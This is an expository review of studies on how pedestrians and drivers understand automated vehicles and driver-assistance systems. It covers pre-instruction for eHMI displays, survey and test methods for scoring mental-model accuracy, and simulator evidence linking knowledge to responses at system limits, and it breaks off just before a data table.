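# Teaching Pedestrians and Drivers How Automated Vehicles Behave: Instruction, Educational Interfaces and Their Measured Effects

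## Why people misjudge automated vehicles, and what an accurate mental model contains

In automated vehicles, software does some or all of the driving. People who sit in them or walk in front of them act on beliefs about what the software will do next, and those beliefs are often wrong. Researchers have tried to correct these beliefs by explaining the vehicle before a person meets or uses it (pre-instruction), by training drivers, and by building in-vehicle interfaces that teach during the drive.

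In *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, Liu and Hirayama (2023) staged an encounter in an underground car park in Japan between a pedestrian and a car whose driver was hidden behind mirror film. When the car stopped in front of the pedestrian, a display behind the windscreen showed the word "ugokimasen", roughly "not moving", which they chose partly because it is vague in Japanese. A pedestrian might think the car has broken down and needs help. Even someone who correctly guesses that it has stopped to let people pass cannot tell how long it will wait.

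The other case comes from a driving simulator study, *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The car is steering itself along a highway at 80 km/h through thin fog, with a sharp curve ahead, when a voice calls "Take over!" Only the curve triggers the call, because the system can handle fog if visibility is at least 40 m but cannot handle a curve with a radius under 230 m. A driver who sees both may hesitate over whether to brake or steer first. There is little time to hesitate, because the call comes ten seconds before the system reaches its limit, and earlier research cited in the paper found that drivers take about ten seconds to respond and another 25 to 30 to gain steady control. A driver who blames the fog will also expect no trouble from the same curve on a clear day.

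### Levels, limits and signals

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road constantly, ready to correct it. The usual example is lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance to the car ahead. At Level 3, the system also monitors the road, so the driver may stop watching but must take over on request. At Level 4, the system needs no driver to fall back on but still works only under set conditions. *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation* (Božović, 2026) puts Waymo's cars at this level. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) uses "automated driving system" (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. Systems at Levels 1 and 2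 are driver assistance.

The set conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, make up the operational design domain (ODD). When a Level 3 system is about to leave its ODD, it issues a request to intervene (RtI), like the "Take over!" in the simulator. The display in the car park is an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which is any light, sound or screen on the outside of a vehicle that signals the vehicle's state or intention to other road users.

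Knowing a car's automation level is of limited help to its driver. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, call the line between Levels 2 and 3 "both highly technical and highly tenuous". A driver wants to know whether the car can change lanes or get round a roundabout, and can't learn either from the level number. The same car may also handle one situation and fail in another that looks identical to the driver.

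### Mental model, situation awareness and trust

A mental model is a person's lasting set of beliefs about what a system does, how it works and where it fails. Situation awareness is what the person perceives, understands and expects at a given moment. Liu and Hirayama treat situation awareness as the mental model applied to one scene, so an error in the model recurs in every scene where it is relevant.

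Trust is an attitude, which Carsten and Martens define as confidence that the system will act as the driver expects, to the driver's benefit. Low trust can be well calibrated if the system is unreliable. In *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, Liu and Hiraoka describe overtrust as trusting the system with a task it cannot do. The same confidence can therefore be justified on a clear motorway but amount to overtrust in snow. This change is hard to detect from inside the car because the driver does not fully know what the system cannot do, and the system cannot directly measure the driver's trust.

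One of their examples shows how a false belief leads to a driving error. Adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking both slow the car, so a driver may confuse them. But adaptive cruise control is meant to reduce the driver's effort, and some versions hand back control below a minimum speed. A driver who confuses the two expects the car to stop by itself behind stopped traffic, and so doesn't brake.

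Both papers also cite a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida. The car's Level 2 system failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway in strong sunlight. According to Liu and Hiraoka's account of the investigation, the driver had held the wheel for 25 seconds of the preceding 37 minutes. They infer that the driver trusted the system too much, which fits how little the driver held the wheel, but any claim about what the driver believed is a guess.

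### From belief to act

Liu and several co-authors have set out the path from belief to act as a cognition-decision-behaviour model. For the pedestrian in the car park it runs as follows:

1. Perception: the pedestrian notices the stopped car, the empty seat and the lit word.
2. Comprehension: the pedestrian works out what these mean, drawing on the mental model.
3. Projection: the pedestrian predicts what the car will do in the next few seconds, again from the mental model.
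4. Perceived risk: the prediction produces a sense of danger or of safety.
5. Comparison: the pedestrian weighs that sense against the amount of risk he or she accepts. This step comes from risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people grow bolder when perceived risk falls below the accepted level and more careful when it rises above it.
6. Action: the pedestrian crosses, waits or hurries, which changes the scene, and the process starts again.

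Suppose the pedestrian takes "not moving" for a breakdown notice. Perception is correct but comprehension is wrong, which leads to the projection that the car will stay put indefinitely. Perceived risk drops, and the pedestrian may dawdle in front of a car that is about to leave. Another pedestrian, who doesn't know when the car will start, expects it to move at any moment and hangs back, although it would have waited. Looking harder would not help either pedestrian, because they lack knowledge of how the car behaves.

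Liu and Hiraoka add that drivers' opinions of their own skill also affect the risk they perceive, so an overconfident driver feels safer than the situation warrants. They also add that drivers' mental models change when they compare what they expected the vehicle to do with what it did. A false belief can last for years if no event on the road contradicts it.

Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Causal Discovery for Pedestrians-Autonomous Personal Mobility Vehicle Interactions With eHMIs*, tested the pedestrian model on 42 people, mostly young men. The vehicle was a small self-driving wheelchair with a screen and a loudspeaker. It approached an indoor crossing at up to 1.67 m/s, about a brisk walking pace, and stopped. Its eHMI stayed silent, announced "I will stop" before braking, announced it as braking began, or announced "I stopped" afterwards. After each of 504 trials, participants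 rated from 1 to 5 how easy the vehicle's intentions were to understand, how easy its behaviour was to predict, and how much danger, trust, relief and hesitation they felt. A camera timed how long they took to start crossing, to cross and to walk on.

To find which of these nine variables drive which, the researchers used an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, or x = Ax + e, where the entries of A give the strength of each causal arrow. If the noise does not follow a bell curve, the algorithm can infer an arrow's direction from the data, because a regression leaves a remainder independent of the predictor only when the effect is regressed on its cause. The algorithm finds the variable most independent of such remainders, subtracts its influence from the others, and repeats until it has ordered all the variables.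 The researchers reran it on 5,000 resampled data sets and kept the arrows that recurred in more than 30% of them.

The results broadly followed the model. Ease of understanding raised ease of prediction in every resample. Both raised trust, and trust raised relief. Poor understanding, poor prediction and low trust increased the sense of danger and hesitation, and hesitant people started later. Once they had stepped out, none of the six ratings affected their walking times. Oddly, a stronger sense of danger directly shortened the time to start (−0.29 in standardised units). It also lengthened that time by increasing hesitation, but the total effect was still a shorter time to start (−0.14).

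This is weaker support for the model than it first appears. The researchers decided in advance that understanding was the input and walking times were the outputs, so the data could only determine how the variables in between were connected. They also acknowledge that the near-perfect fit may be a sign of overfitting. The vehicle was a wheelchair moving at walking pace, which is less threatening than a car. Participants also rated how easy the vehicle was to understand, so someone who confidently misread it would have scored high. The study supports a link from feeling that one understands the vehicle to starting to walk sooner, but it doesn't show whether that understanding was correct.

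### What an accurate model contains

A person needs several kinds of facts to get comprehension and projection right. The table groups these facts by kind, using the car park and the simulator as examples.

| Kind of knowledge | Pedestrian in the car park | Driver of the Level 3 car |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | The car detects people and stops for them with nobody at the wheel. | The car keeps its lane and holds 80 km/h, or follows the vehicle ahead. |
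| Limits and thresholds | The sensors detect a person only within a certain range. | The system cannot drive in curves with a radius under 230 m or with visibility under 40 m. |
| Meaning and timing of signals | "Not moving" appears once the car has stopped. Two blinks after the pedestrian has crossed mean that it will leave; the display then goes dark and the car moves. | "Take over!" comes ten seconds before the limit. Past the limit, the system switches off. |
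| Reasons | The car has stopped because it detected a pedestrian; it has not broken down. | In a sharp curve or thick fog the system has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles ahead. |
| The person's own duties | The pedestrian decides whether and when to cross. | The driver need not watch the road constantly but must take over on request. |

The pedestrian's entry for limits is vague because the research on those limits is vague. Liu and Hirayama list unknown sensor range as one reason people misjudge an eHMI, but the five facts on their instruction sheet all concern the display and the car's departure. A pedestrian could learn all five and still not know whether the car will detect somebody stepping out from behind a pillar.

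Thresholds matter most when a condition comes in degrees. A pedestrian crossing is either present or absent, as Matsuo and colleagues point out, but fog thickens gradually, so a driver warned only about "fog" can't tell when the system will stop working reliably. Thresholds can also be hard to use. Road signs in Matsuo and colleagues' simulator showed the curvature ahead, but a driver would have to judge 40 m of visibility by eye.

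People misjudge a system when its signals are hard to notice, or when they assume it will warn them. Carsten and Martens observe that drivers expect a system to work well once it is on, and to warn them if it stops doing so. In the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class of the time, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the system was on but not working properly. Drivers watching the road would see this change only by chance. The timing of signals also matters for pedestrians. Participants in a study by Liu and colleagues found the wheelchair's intentions easier to understand when it announced a stop before or during braking than when it did so afterwards.

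Drivers who understand why a system has its limits can predict failures that a list of limits leaves out. A driver who knows that lane keeping depends on a camera finding the painted lines can infer that it will fail where the paint is worn, even if the manual never mentions worn paint.

A driver's duties change with the level of automation, so a habit that is acceptable in a Level 3 car, such as looking away from the road, is dangerous in a Level 2 car. Liu and Hirayama designed their display for pedestrians to show the car's state instead of "You go first", so that responsibility for crossing stays with the pedestrian.

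### What drivers get wrong

Most of the survey evidence concerns driver assistance. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 287 owners of Level 2 cars in China, nearly all men. Their cars offered newer functions such as automatic lane changing. The owners rated their agreement with 49 statements, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how close it was to the correct one. Random answers would average 50. The owners averaged 68.4 on what adaptive cruise control does, 62.2 on the limits of their systems, 56.2 on lane centring and 56.0 on the newer functions. Only 27 owners (9%) had a relatively strong grasp of both cruise control and lane centring.

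Owners in this sample knew what cruise control does better than they knew the limits, but they knew the limits better than they knew lane centring or the newer functions. Scores on limits varied widely, from 15.4 to 92.3. The older surveys that Huang and colleagues review found poor knowledge of limits, even for cruise control. In one, only 42% of owners knew of all three limitations it mentioned. In a more recent one, 47% held misconceptions, such as believing that the system would have no difficulty on curvy roads or when approaching a stationary vehicle.

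Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers' Mental Model*, reanalysed the same 287 sets of answers to separate knowledge from a tendency to say yes. On their measure of knowledge, where zero means no ability to tell true statements from false ones, the owners averaged 0.4 for both cruise control and limits, so the gap between those two disappeared. They averaged 0.3 for lane centring and 0.2 for the newer functions. The owners also tended strongly to say yes throughout. The researchers interpreted this as a tendency to believe that functions exist, but the owners also leaned towards yes on statements about limits, so part of it may be a habit of agreeing with survey items.

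Trust correlated with this bias towards believing in functions, but not with knowledge. People who had owned their car for less than a year knew more about lane centring than longer-term owners, and length of ownership made no difference to other knowledge. The researchers' explanation is that failures are rare in daily driving, so drivers' first impressions are seldom corrected.

Some drivers do not know whether they use adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. *I don't know if I use it* (Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker, 2026) reanalysed a survey of 838 licensed drivers and found that 6.4% were unsure about adaptive cruise control and 3.7% about lane keeping. People who drove under 5,000 km a year, owned no car or were under 30 were overrepresented among them, though the lane keeping group had only 31 people. The survey question could not identify drivers who were sure but mistaken, because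 they would have answered yes or no.

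## Measuring whether a mental model is accurate

Drivers can be confident and wrong, so their answers have to be checked against the car. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked whether 1,487 vehicle owners in the United States knew which systems their cars had. All owned models from 2021 or later that, according to a catalogue of factory equipment, came with both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard, so anyone who said their car lacked either system was wrong. Of these owners, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping.

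Researchers need a written statement of what the system really has and does to score accuracy, and a catalogue like this provides one. But because the right answer was always yes, an owner who said yes to everything would have scored full marks. The survey could therefore catch errors in only one direction, and could not find people who count on a system that their car doesn't have.

In a simulator study, researchers determine the correct answers to a mental model test when they program the car. Matsuo and colleagues, who gave their drivers a 13-item test, set the system's limits for curves and fog themselves. In a Wizard of Oz study, such as Liu and Hirayama's car park encounter, a hidden person plays the part of the automation. The correct answers come from that person's script and are valid only as long as the person follows it.

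For cars on the road, the answer key has to come from the manual for the particular model. Huang and colleagues scored each owner's answers that way. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, gave new owners the same statements whichever car they had bought, and acknowledge that cruise control systems differ considerably in function and limits. One statement, that the system "can be activated at a standstill", is true of some systems and false of others, so an owner who answers correctly for their own car can be marked wrong unless the key changes with the car.

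### Asking people how well they understand

The easiest measure to collect is a self-rating. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, collected both self-ratings and test scores from 2,267 Americans who had bought their cars within the past five years. Among those whose cars had adaptive cruise control, 44% of new-car buyers chose the top category for how well they understood it, compared with 38% of used-car buyers. On a true/false test about cruise control, new-car buyers got 64.7% right and used-car buyers 65.1%. New-car buyers also rated their understanding of lane centring higher than used-car buyers did, but scored no better on it.

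Drivers' ratings of their own improvement are also an unreliable measure of accuracy. Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, taught 39 drivers little more than how to switch adaptive cruise control on and off and set its speed. At the end, 36 of them said that their knowledge of its functions and limitations had improved. Their knowledge may have improved, but they had answered only 47% of the questions on limitations correctly. Self-ratings measure confidence, so they are useful only alongside a test of knowledge.

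### Questions with right answers

A true/false test covers many facts in a few minutes and treats everyone alike. Its best-known weakness is guessing. As Mason and colleagues point out, a driver who knows nothing will get about half the answers right, so 65% is much less impressive than it looks. If people either know an answer or toss a coin, the share they know is:

(score − chance score) / (100% − chance score)

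Corrected for guessing, a score of 65% on a true/false test becomes 15/50, or 30%. The formula is rough because it treats every wrong answer as an unlucky guess, whereas a driver with a firm false belief gets the item wrong every time. A driver with several such beliefs can score below chance.

A leaning towards yes distorts the percentage as well. Of the 49 statements in Huang and colleagues' survey, 34 were true and 15 false. An owner who accepts 95% of the statements, true and false alike, knows nothing but scores 67%. An owner who accepts 67% of the true statements and 33% of the false ones also scores 67%, and does know something. To separate these cases, the researchers used signal detection theory, in which a true statement is a signal and a false one is noise. H is the share of true statements that a driver accepts, F is the share of false statements that the driver accepts, and z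 converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures knowledge, and c is negative for someone who tends to answer yes. The owner who accepts nearly everything has a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.64. The more discerning owner has a d′ of 0.88 and a c of 0.

The owners in Huang and colleagues' study rated their agreement with each statement on a six-point scale, and each rating counted partly as a yes and partly as a no. A rating of 5 counts as 0.8 of a yes. On a true statement it adds 0.8 to the hits and 0.2 to the misses, and on a false one it adds 0.8 to the false alarms and 0.2 to the correct rejections. This keeps information that a plain yes or no would lose. However, a driver may choose 4 instead of 6 because the system works only some of the time or because the driver is unsure, and the scoring treats both cases the same.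 Huang, Yan and He (2023), in *Assessing Drivers' Mental Model of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, recommend d′ and c for another reason. Researchers have computed percentage scores in so many ways that results from different studies are hard to compare.

A test statement can also suggest its own answer. Someone who has never wondered whether cruise control detects motorcycles may start to doubt that it does after reading a statement about it. Mason and colleagues put their test before every question that named or described the systems, so people at least couldn't learn the answers from the rest of the survey.

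### Predictions and interviews

Open questions about a described scene avoid the 50% chance of guessing correctly on a two-choice question. In one question used by Gaspar and colleagues, the driver sees a drawing of a curve with two cars ahead, A and B, and must explain what the cruise control might do and why. A good answer mentions that the system may detect car B, because B is directly in front on the curve, or that it may stop detecting car A and then slow down or speed up depending on the set speed. Participants could also type "I do not know".

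This method is closer to what a driver does on the road than judging a general statement, because the driver has to apply a limit to a particular scene. It also suits pedestrians. Researchers can show them a stopped car with a lit display and ask what it will do next and when. The method is laborious, because somebody has to decide in advance which ideas earn credit and then read every answer. People who write little may know more than they put down, and there is time for only a few scenes.

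Interviews can uncover false beliefs that a questionnaire writer would not have thought to list, such as a wrong idea of what the sensor is. *Some Characteristics of Mental Models of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but follows up on what people say. These revealed gaps in drivers' understanding of the systems' hardware, software and limits. But interviews are slow and hard to score, and a follow-up question can prompt people to invent a theory on the spot. They are most useful before the questionnaire is written, as a source of wrong answers to test for.

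### The mental model assessment and its scoring

Gaspar and colleagues' mental model assessment has 20 true/false statements about adaptive cruise control and three scenes with open-ended answers. In the version Carney and colleagues used, answers about functions earn up to 8 points and answers about limits up to 15, and people rate their confidence in each true/false answer as high, moderate, slight or none.

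One function item, that the system "adjusts the speed to match faster vehicles ahead", is false because the car will not exceed the speed the driver has set. The limit items include the true statement that the system may not correctly detect stopped vehicles in the lane and the false statement that it reacts to stationary objects such as a cone or a tyre.

Carney and colleagues gave the assessment to 37 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. In the first week they averaged 89.5% on the 8 points for functions, 57.5% on the 15 points for limits, and 68.6% overall.

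All three scenes are about limits, which leaves 8 true/false items on functions and 12 on limits. Someone who only guesses should get 4 of the 8 and 6 of the 12 right, and score nothing on the scenes. The last column applies the correction for guessing.

| Part | Points | Expected from guessing | New owners in week 1 | Share known after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 8 | 4 (50%) | 89.5% | 79% |
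| Limits | 15 | 6 (40%) | 57.5% | 29% |
| Total | 23 | 10 (43%) | 68.6% | 44% |

The owners knew most of what the system does but, on this estimate, less than a third of what it can't do. This gap is not apparent from their total score of 68.6%. A driver who knew every function and guessed at every limit would average 14 points, or 61%, not far below the owners' total. A driver who missed half the functions but got 12 of the 15 limits right would score 70%. The second driver would be much better prepared for a stopped car in the lane, but would score only about 9 percentage points higher than the first.

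The assessment can distinguish between groups, but its score on limits can't reliably distinguish a driver with some knowledge from one with none. About one in five people guessing at random would get at least 8 of the 15 points on limits, and the new owners averaged only 8.6.

Totals from different versions can't be compared either. Gaspar and colleagues' original had 14 extra questions on working the controls, such as how to change the following distance, and they counted these as functions. Their poorly taught drivers averaged 66% overall, close to the new owners' 68.6%, but on limits, where both versions had 15 points, they averaged 47% against the owners' 57.5%. Mason and colleagues later expanded the assessment to 28 true/false items, 16 on cruise control and 12 on lane centring, with no scenes, so guessing would score 50% on average.

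### Telling confident error from known ignorance

Two drivers who each get 13 of 20 statements right have the same accuracy score, even if one marks all seven wrong answers "no confidence" and the other marks them "high confidence". The first driver knows where the gaps in their understanding are and may keep a foot near the brake, while the second has no reason to.

To measure calibration, Mason and colleagues divided each person's confidence percentage by their percentage of correct answers. The averages were between 0.98 and 1.09, but a ratio near 1 doesn't establish good calibration, because the two percentages are on different scales. Someone who knows nothing would get about 50% of the answers right by guessing, and if their confidence was halfway between "none" and "high", their ratio would be 1. Because the ratio uses totals, it also can't show whether a driver was more confident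 about the right answers than the wrong ones.

Confidence percentages can't be compared directly between reports because the scoring differs. Carney and colleagues scored the four confidence levels from 1 to 4 and divided by 4, so a driver with no confidence in anything gets 25%. The same driver gets 0% under the scoring used by Mason and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 3. On that scale, the new owners' first-week confidence falls from 70.6% to 61%, slightly below the 62.5% to 65.3% for car buyers in the larger survey.

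A better method is to sort every answer into one of four groups (confident and right, confident and wrong, doubtful and right, doubtful and wrong) and report the share of all answers that are confident and wrong. That share is 0% for the first driver above and 35% for the second.

Mohammad and colleagues sorted the owners in their study this way, counting a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 as confident. More owners were confident about lane keeping (77.5%) than about cruise control (73.4%), although more were wrong about lane keeping. The reasons owners gave for their confidence or doubt also differed between the groups. Owners who were doubtful and wrong tended to say that they had never tried the system or had no information about it. Those who were confident and wrong seldom said that they had used it or that a dealer had explained it, and they unusually often ticked "I don't know" as the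 reason for their confidence. Owners who were doubtful but right tended to blame confusing names. More information would help doubtful owners, but those who are confident and wrong have no obvious reason to look for it.

Researchers can also classify respondents, rather than individual answers, by accuracy and confidence. Mason and colleagues split 3,582 respondents at the median on both measures and classified 736 (21%) as having weak understanding and high confidence. Carney and colleagues found a similar group of 12 among their 37 owners at the end of the study. A median split classifies about half the sample as "weak" regardless of how much people know, so the 21% does not estimate how many drivers are dangerously wrong.

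Drivers who know they are uninformed can still drive unsafely. Mohammad and colleagues cite work by Lenneman and colleagues in which misinformed but confident drivers made more lapses and errors on the road, while uninformed drivers, who usually reported low confidence, also drove in riskier ways.

### Why trust, comfort and acceptance are not accuracy

Many studies report trust, comfort (feeling at ease with the system) or acceptance (finding it useful and wanting to use it). These ratings have no right answers, so they don't measure whether a mental model is accurate. In Mason and colleagues' survey, 79% of buyers agreed that they could trust adaptive cruise control and 88% that it was useful, while their test scores were about 15 points above chance. The six ratings that Liu and colleagues collected at their wheelchair crossing, including trust and relief, also have no right answers.

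Trust is a poor stand-in for knowledge because the two mostly don't rise and fall together. *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors, Mental Models* (Aldugom, Izen and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study by Dickie and Boyle in which drivers reported high trust whether they were aware of the system's limits, unaware of them or unsure. In another study in the review, training improved drivers' mental models, but their mental-model scores afterwards did not correlate with their trust.

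When researchers do find a link between knowledge and trust, its direction casts doubt on treating high trust as a sign of success. Among people who did not own a car with driver assistance, DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) found that those who knew more about what the systems can do trusted them less, while those who tended to believe the systems were capable trusted them more. They found neither relationship among owners, but that sample was small and they call for a larger one.

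Drivers' knowledge of a system can also change without their trust changing, so measuring only trust can miss what they learned. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), 26 drivers in a simulator encountered a stationary vehicle in their lane. After the cruise control failed to deal with it, the drivers understood the system more accurately, but their trust in it did not change.

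An explanation can make people more comfortable without teaching them anything, and it may improve their understanding even if it lowers their trust. Trust is still worth measuring because it may affect whether people use a system at all, but studies should report it separately from understanding.

### Whether scores predict behaviour

A questionnaire score matters for safety only if drivers with better scores drive differently. Gaspar and colleagues tested this with edge cases, which are uncommon situations that the system handles badly or not at all. They screened 231 people with four multiple-choice questions about adaptive cruise control. People with zero or one right answer were eligible for a "weak" group, and people with three or four were eligible for a "strong" group. The researchers excluded the 91 people with two right answers.

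Training then widened the gap between the two groups. Both saw slides and took a 20-minute practice drive with a researcher in the car. The weak group learned how to work the controls. The strong group also saw diagrams of what the system does and where it fails, and got fuller answers to their questions. The strong group averaged 92% on the system's limits in the assessment afterward, compared with 47% for the weak group.

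The 78 drivers, 39 in each group, then drove for about 40 minutes on a simulated highway. In three events the cruise control did not respond to an obstacle:

- The car ahead changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle, which the system ignored while speeding up to 70 mph.
- The car ahead changed lanes and revealed roadworks.
- The car ahead drifted towards the shoulder, and the system lost track of it and sped up.

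Among drivers who switched the cruise control off, the weak group did so later across the three events, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07). The weak group also came closer to the obstacles (p = .04). Five drivers in the weak group and two in the strong group hit the motorcycle, and one in the strong group hit the drifting car. Carney and colleagues later reanalysed these drives, counting either braking or steering as the first response so that they could include drivers who swerved without switching the system off. On this measure, the strong group responded significantly faster in all three events.

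In a fourth event, the obstacle was a slow car that the system did detect. The two groups took about equally long to switch the system off, which fits the idea that knowing its limits helps only when it reaches one. However, only 9 drivers in the strong group left it on, compared with 16 in the weak group. Because the cruise control was handling the slow car, this difference could mean either that the strong group was prudent or that it trusted the system too little.

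Drivers with higher assessment scores tended to switch the system off faster in the three events where it did not respond, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.36. The scores therefore account for roughly a tenth of the variation in response time. In the journal version of the experiment, *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues attribute the weak group's delay to uncertainty about what the system would do.

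The experiment can't show that knowledge alone caused the difference between the groups. The researchers did not assign people to groups at random, and 18 drivers in the strong group had used adaptive cruise control before, compared with 3 in the weak group. That experience could have produced both the higher scores and the faster responses. The correlations have the same problem, because they pool two groups that the researchers had selected and trained to differ widely.

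The result is less clear in a sample without that selection. Carney and colleagues put 27 of their new owners through the same drive at the end of their study, and scores did not predict response time in any of the three events. They attribute this to the small sample, with some justification. With 27 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant, so the test would miss a real link as strong as the one in the earlier experiment more than half the time. When they added the strong and weak groups back in, the correlations became significant, but they could also reflect other differences between those groups.

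Other measures of behaviour give similar results. Benson and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced vehicle technology*, found that drivers with more accurate models looked at the road ahead more often early in a simulated drive, before anything had gone wrong. Aldugom and colleagues reported that this difference shrank as drivers spent more time with the system. In Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues' simulator, the safety margins of drivers who had used the system before correlated strongly with their beliefs about what it would do in that situation. Their trust showed no such correlation with their behaviour. The samples are small, but it is plausible that a driver's belief about stationary vehicles predicts what happens at one better than a total score over 23 questions does.

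Behaviour is the measure closest to safety, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A driver may respond late because of a false belief about the system, or because they were looking away or there was a car in the next lane. Responding in time doesn't prove knowledge either. In Gaspar and colleagues' experiment, almost everyone switched the system off at the roadworks, including drivers who knew little about its limits.

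Withholding a warning helps researchers tell whether drivers understand the system or only respond to its alarm. If the system reaches a limit without sounding the alarm and the driver still acts, the driver must have noticed the danger some other way. This is a fair test at Level 2, but at Level 3 drivers may look away, so even a driver who understands their duties accurately may respond slowly to a silent failure.

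### Choosing measures

1. Write the answer key for the exact vehicle and software version, or for the script of the hidden operator. Cover functions, limits with their thresholds, signals, reasons and the person's own duties.
2. Interview a few people from the intended audience and note the false beliefs that come up.
3. Turn the key and those beliefs into statements, with as many false ones as true ones in each part. Give limits enough items to score on their own.
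4. Add several scenes and ask what the vehicle will do next and why. Fix the scoring rules before reading any answers, and have a second person score a sample.
5. Ask for confidence after every answer, and offer "I don't know" on the open questions.
6. Report functions and limits separately, each beside its guessing score, together with the share of answers that are confident and wrong. If people seem to agree with everything, report d′ and c as well.
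7. If the claim is about safety, observe behaviour in at least one event that the system cannot handle and one that it can, and match the questions to those events.
8. Measure trust and acceptance if they matter to the project, but keep them out of the accuracy score.

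## Instructing pedestrians before they cross

Pedestrians don't receive manuals for the cars they encounter, so any explanation meant to correct their beliefs has to be brief and come before they cross. Liu and Hirayama tested a brief explanation in a car park, where the same people crossed in front of the same car before and after learning what its display meant.

### The car park experiment

The researchers closed off part of the car park under Toyota Stadium and recruited 32 people, 15 men and 17 women aged 23 to 68. They asked the participants to imagine they had parked at a shopping centre and were walking to the lift. The car was a left-hand-drive Toyota Prius. Drivers in Japan normally sit on the right, so the researchers fitted a dummy steering wheel there and hid the real driver on the left. The car averaged about 4 km/h and never went faster than 8 km/h.

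Each person crossed 20 times, five times in each of four scenarios, always in this order:

1. **Human driver.** Someone at the dummy wheel pretended to drive, stopped, and waved the pedestrian across with a Japanese "after you" gesture.
2. **No display.** The driver's seat was empty, and a sign on the bonnet showed that the car was in autonomous mode.
3. **Unexplained display.** The words "not moving" lit up once the car had stopped.
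4. **Explained display.** The car behaved exactly as before, but the pedestrian had now received the instruction.

In every scenario the car stopped at a line marked by two pylons and waited until the pedestrian had crossed, however long that took.

The instruction began with a sheet of five statements, which the researchers wrote to help people either understand the car's state or predict its next move. In paraphrase:

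1. When the car detects a pedestrian, it stops and then shows the words (prediction).
2. The words mean that the car is not moving (understanding).
3. After the pedestrian has crossed, the words blink twice in two seconds (prediction).
4. The blinking means that the car is about to leave (understanding).
5. The display then goes dark and the car drives off (prediction).

Participants then stood at the roadside, too far away to spot the hidden driver, and watched the car go through this sequence. Afterwards they could ask questions. The researchers began the last five crossings only after confirming that the participant understood, but they report no scores from that check.

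Liu and Hirayama give several reasons for not randomising the order of the scenarios. Starting with a human driver let people get used to the site and provided a baseline. People who saw the display first might have thought it was broken when it was later missing. Comparing the same person before and after instruction also required the instruction to come second. Finally, the scenarios follow the order in which these vehicles are reaching the public. These reasons are sensible for a study in which everybody goes through every scenario, but the researchers acknowledge that the order may have affected the results. A separate group without instruction would have avoided this problem.

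The researchers published preliminary ratings with a colleague, Watanabe, in 2021. The later paper improves the analysis of those ratings and adds the walking data. Both papers appear to report the same experiment, so they are not independent evidence that instruction works.

### What changed after the instruction

After each crossing, participants rated six statements from 1 to 5. The table gives the changes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The p-values are for the change from before to after instruction.

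| Rating | Change when the display was added | Change after instruction | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand the car's intention | +0.64 | +0.44 | .037 |
| Easy to predict its behaviour | +0.54 | +0.60 | .005 |
| Felt danger | −0.56 | −0.33 | .021 |
| Trusted the car | +0.69 | +0.23 | .132 |
| Felt relief | +0.54 | +0.46 | .015 |
| Hesitated | −0.65 | −0.16 | .228 |

Understanding, prediction, danger and relief all improved significantly after the instruction, but trust and hesitation did not. Only prediction improved more with the instruction than it had with the display itself. That fits the instruction sheet, since three of its five statements were about what would happen next.

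Most of the 32 participants seem to have given the same danger rating before and after. The test statistic was zero, which means that everyone whose rating changed felt less danger afterward. If even a dozen people had changed in that direction, the p-value would have been much smaller.

Liu and Hirayama conclude that the instruction brought people's feelings up to the level they had reported with a human driver. Afterwards, none of the six ratings differed significantly from that baseline. However, the unexplained display had already closed most of the gap, leaving only trust and relief significantly lower. After instruction, the trust gap shrank from 0.42 to 0.18 and was no longer significant, but the change itself was not significant, so the data don't show that instruction restored trust.

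The researchers also measured walking speed by tracking each person's neck in video of the crossings. From one second before the car stopped to three seconds after, people averaged 301 pixels per second with the human driver, 295 with no display and 296 with the unexplained display. After the instruction they averaged 281, about 5% slower than before it (p = .025). Liu and Hirayama interpret the slower pace as relaxed walking by people who knew the car would stay put.

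Tiredness is another possible explanation, since these were everyone's last five crossings. The researchers reject it because speeds in the first and last scenarios did not differ significantly. But that difference was 20 pixels per second, larger than the 15 they attribute to the instruction, and it narrowly missed significance (p = .066).

The speed analysis also included fewer people than the paper reports. Technical problems left usable video of 27 participants, and the paper describes the analysis as covering all of them. But its paired tests have 15 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of people compared, so only 16 were included. The analysis of variance implies the same number. It needs a speed for every person at every moment in every scenario, so the software probably dropped anyone who walked into view late or left early.

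### Whether people walked more consistently

Liu and Hirayama's second hypothesis was that instructed pedestrians would walk more consistently from one crossing to the next. They compared the standard deviation of walking speed at each moment, and it was usually lowest after the instruction. This table gives part of their data.

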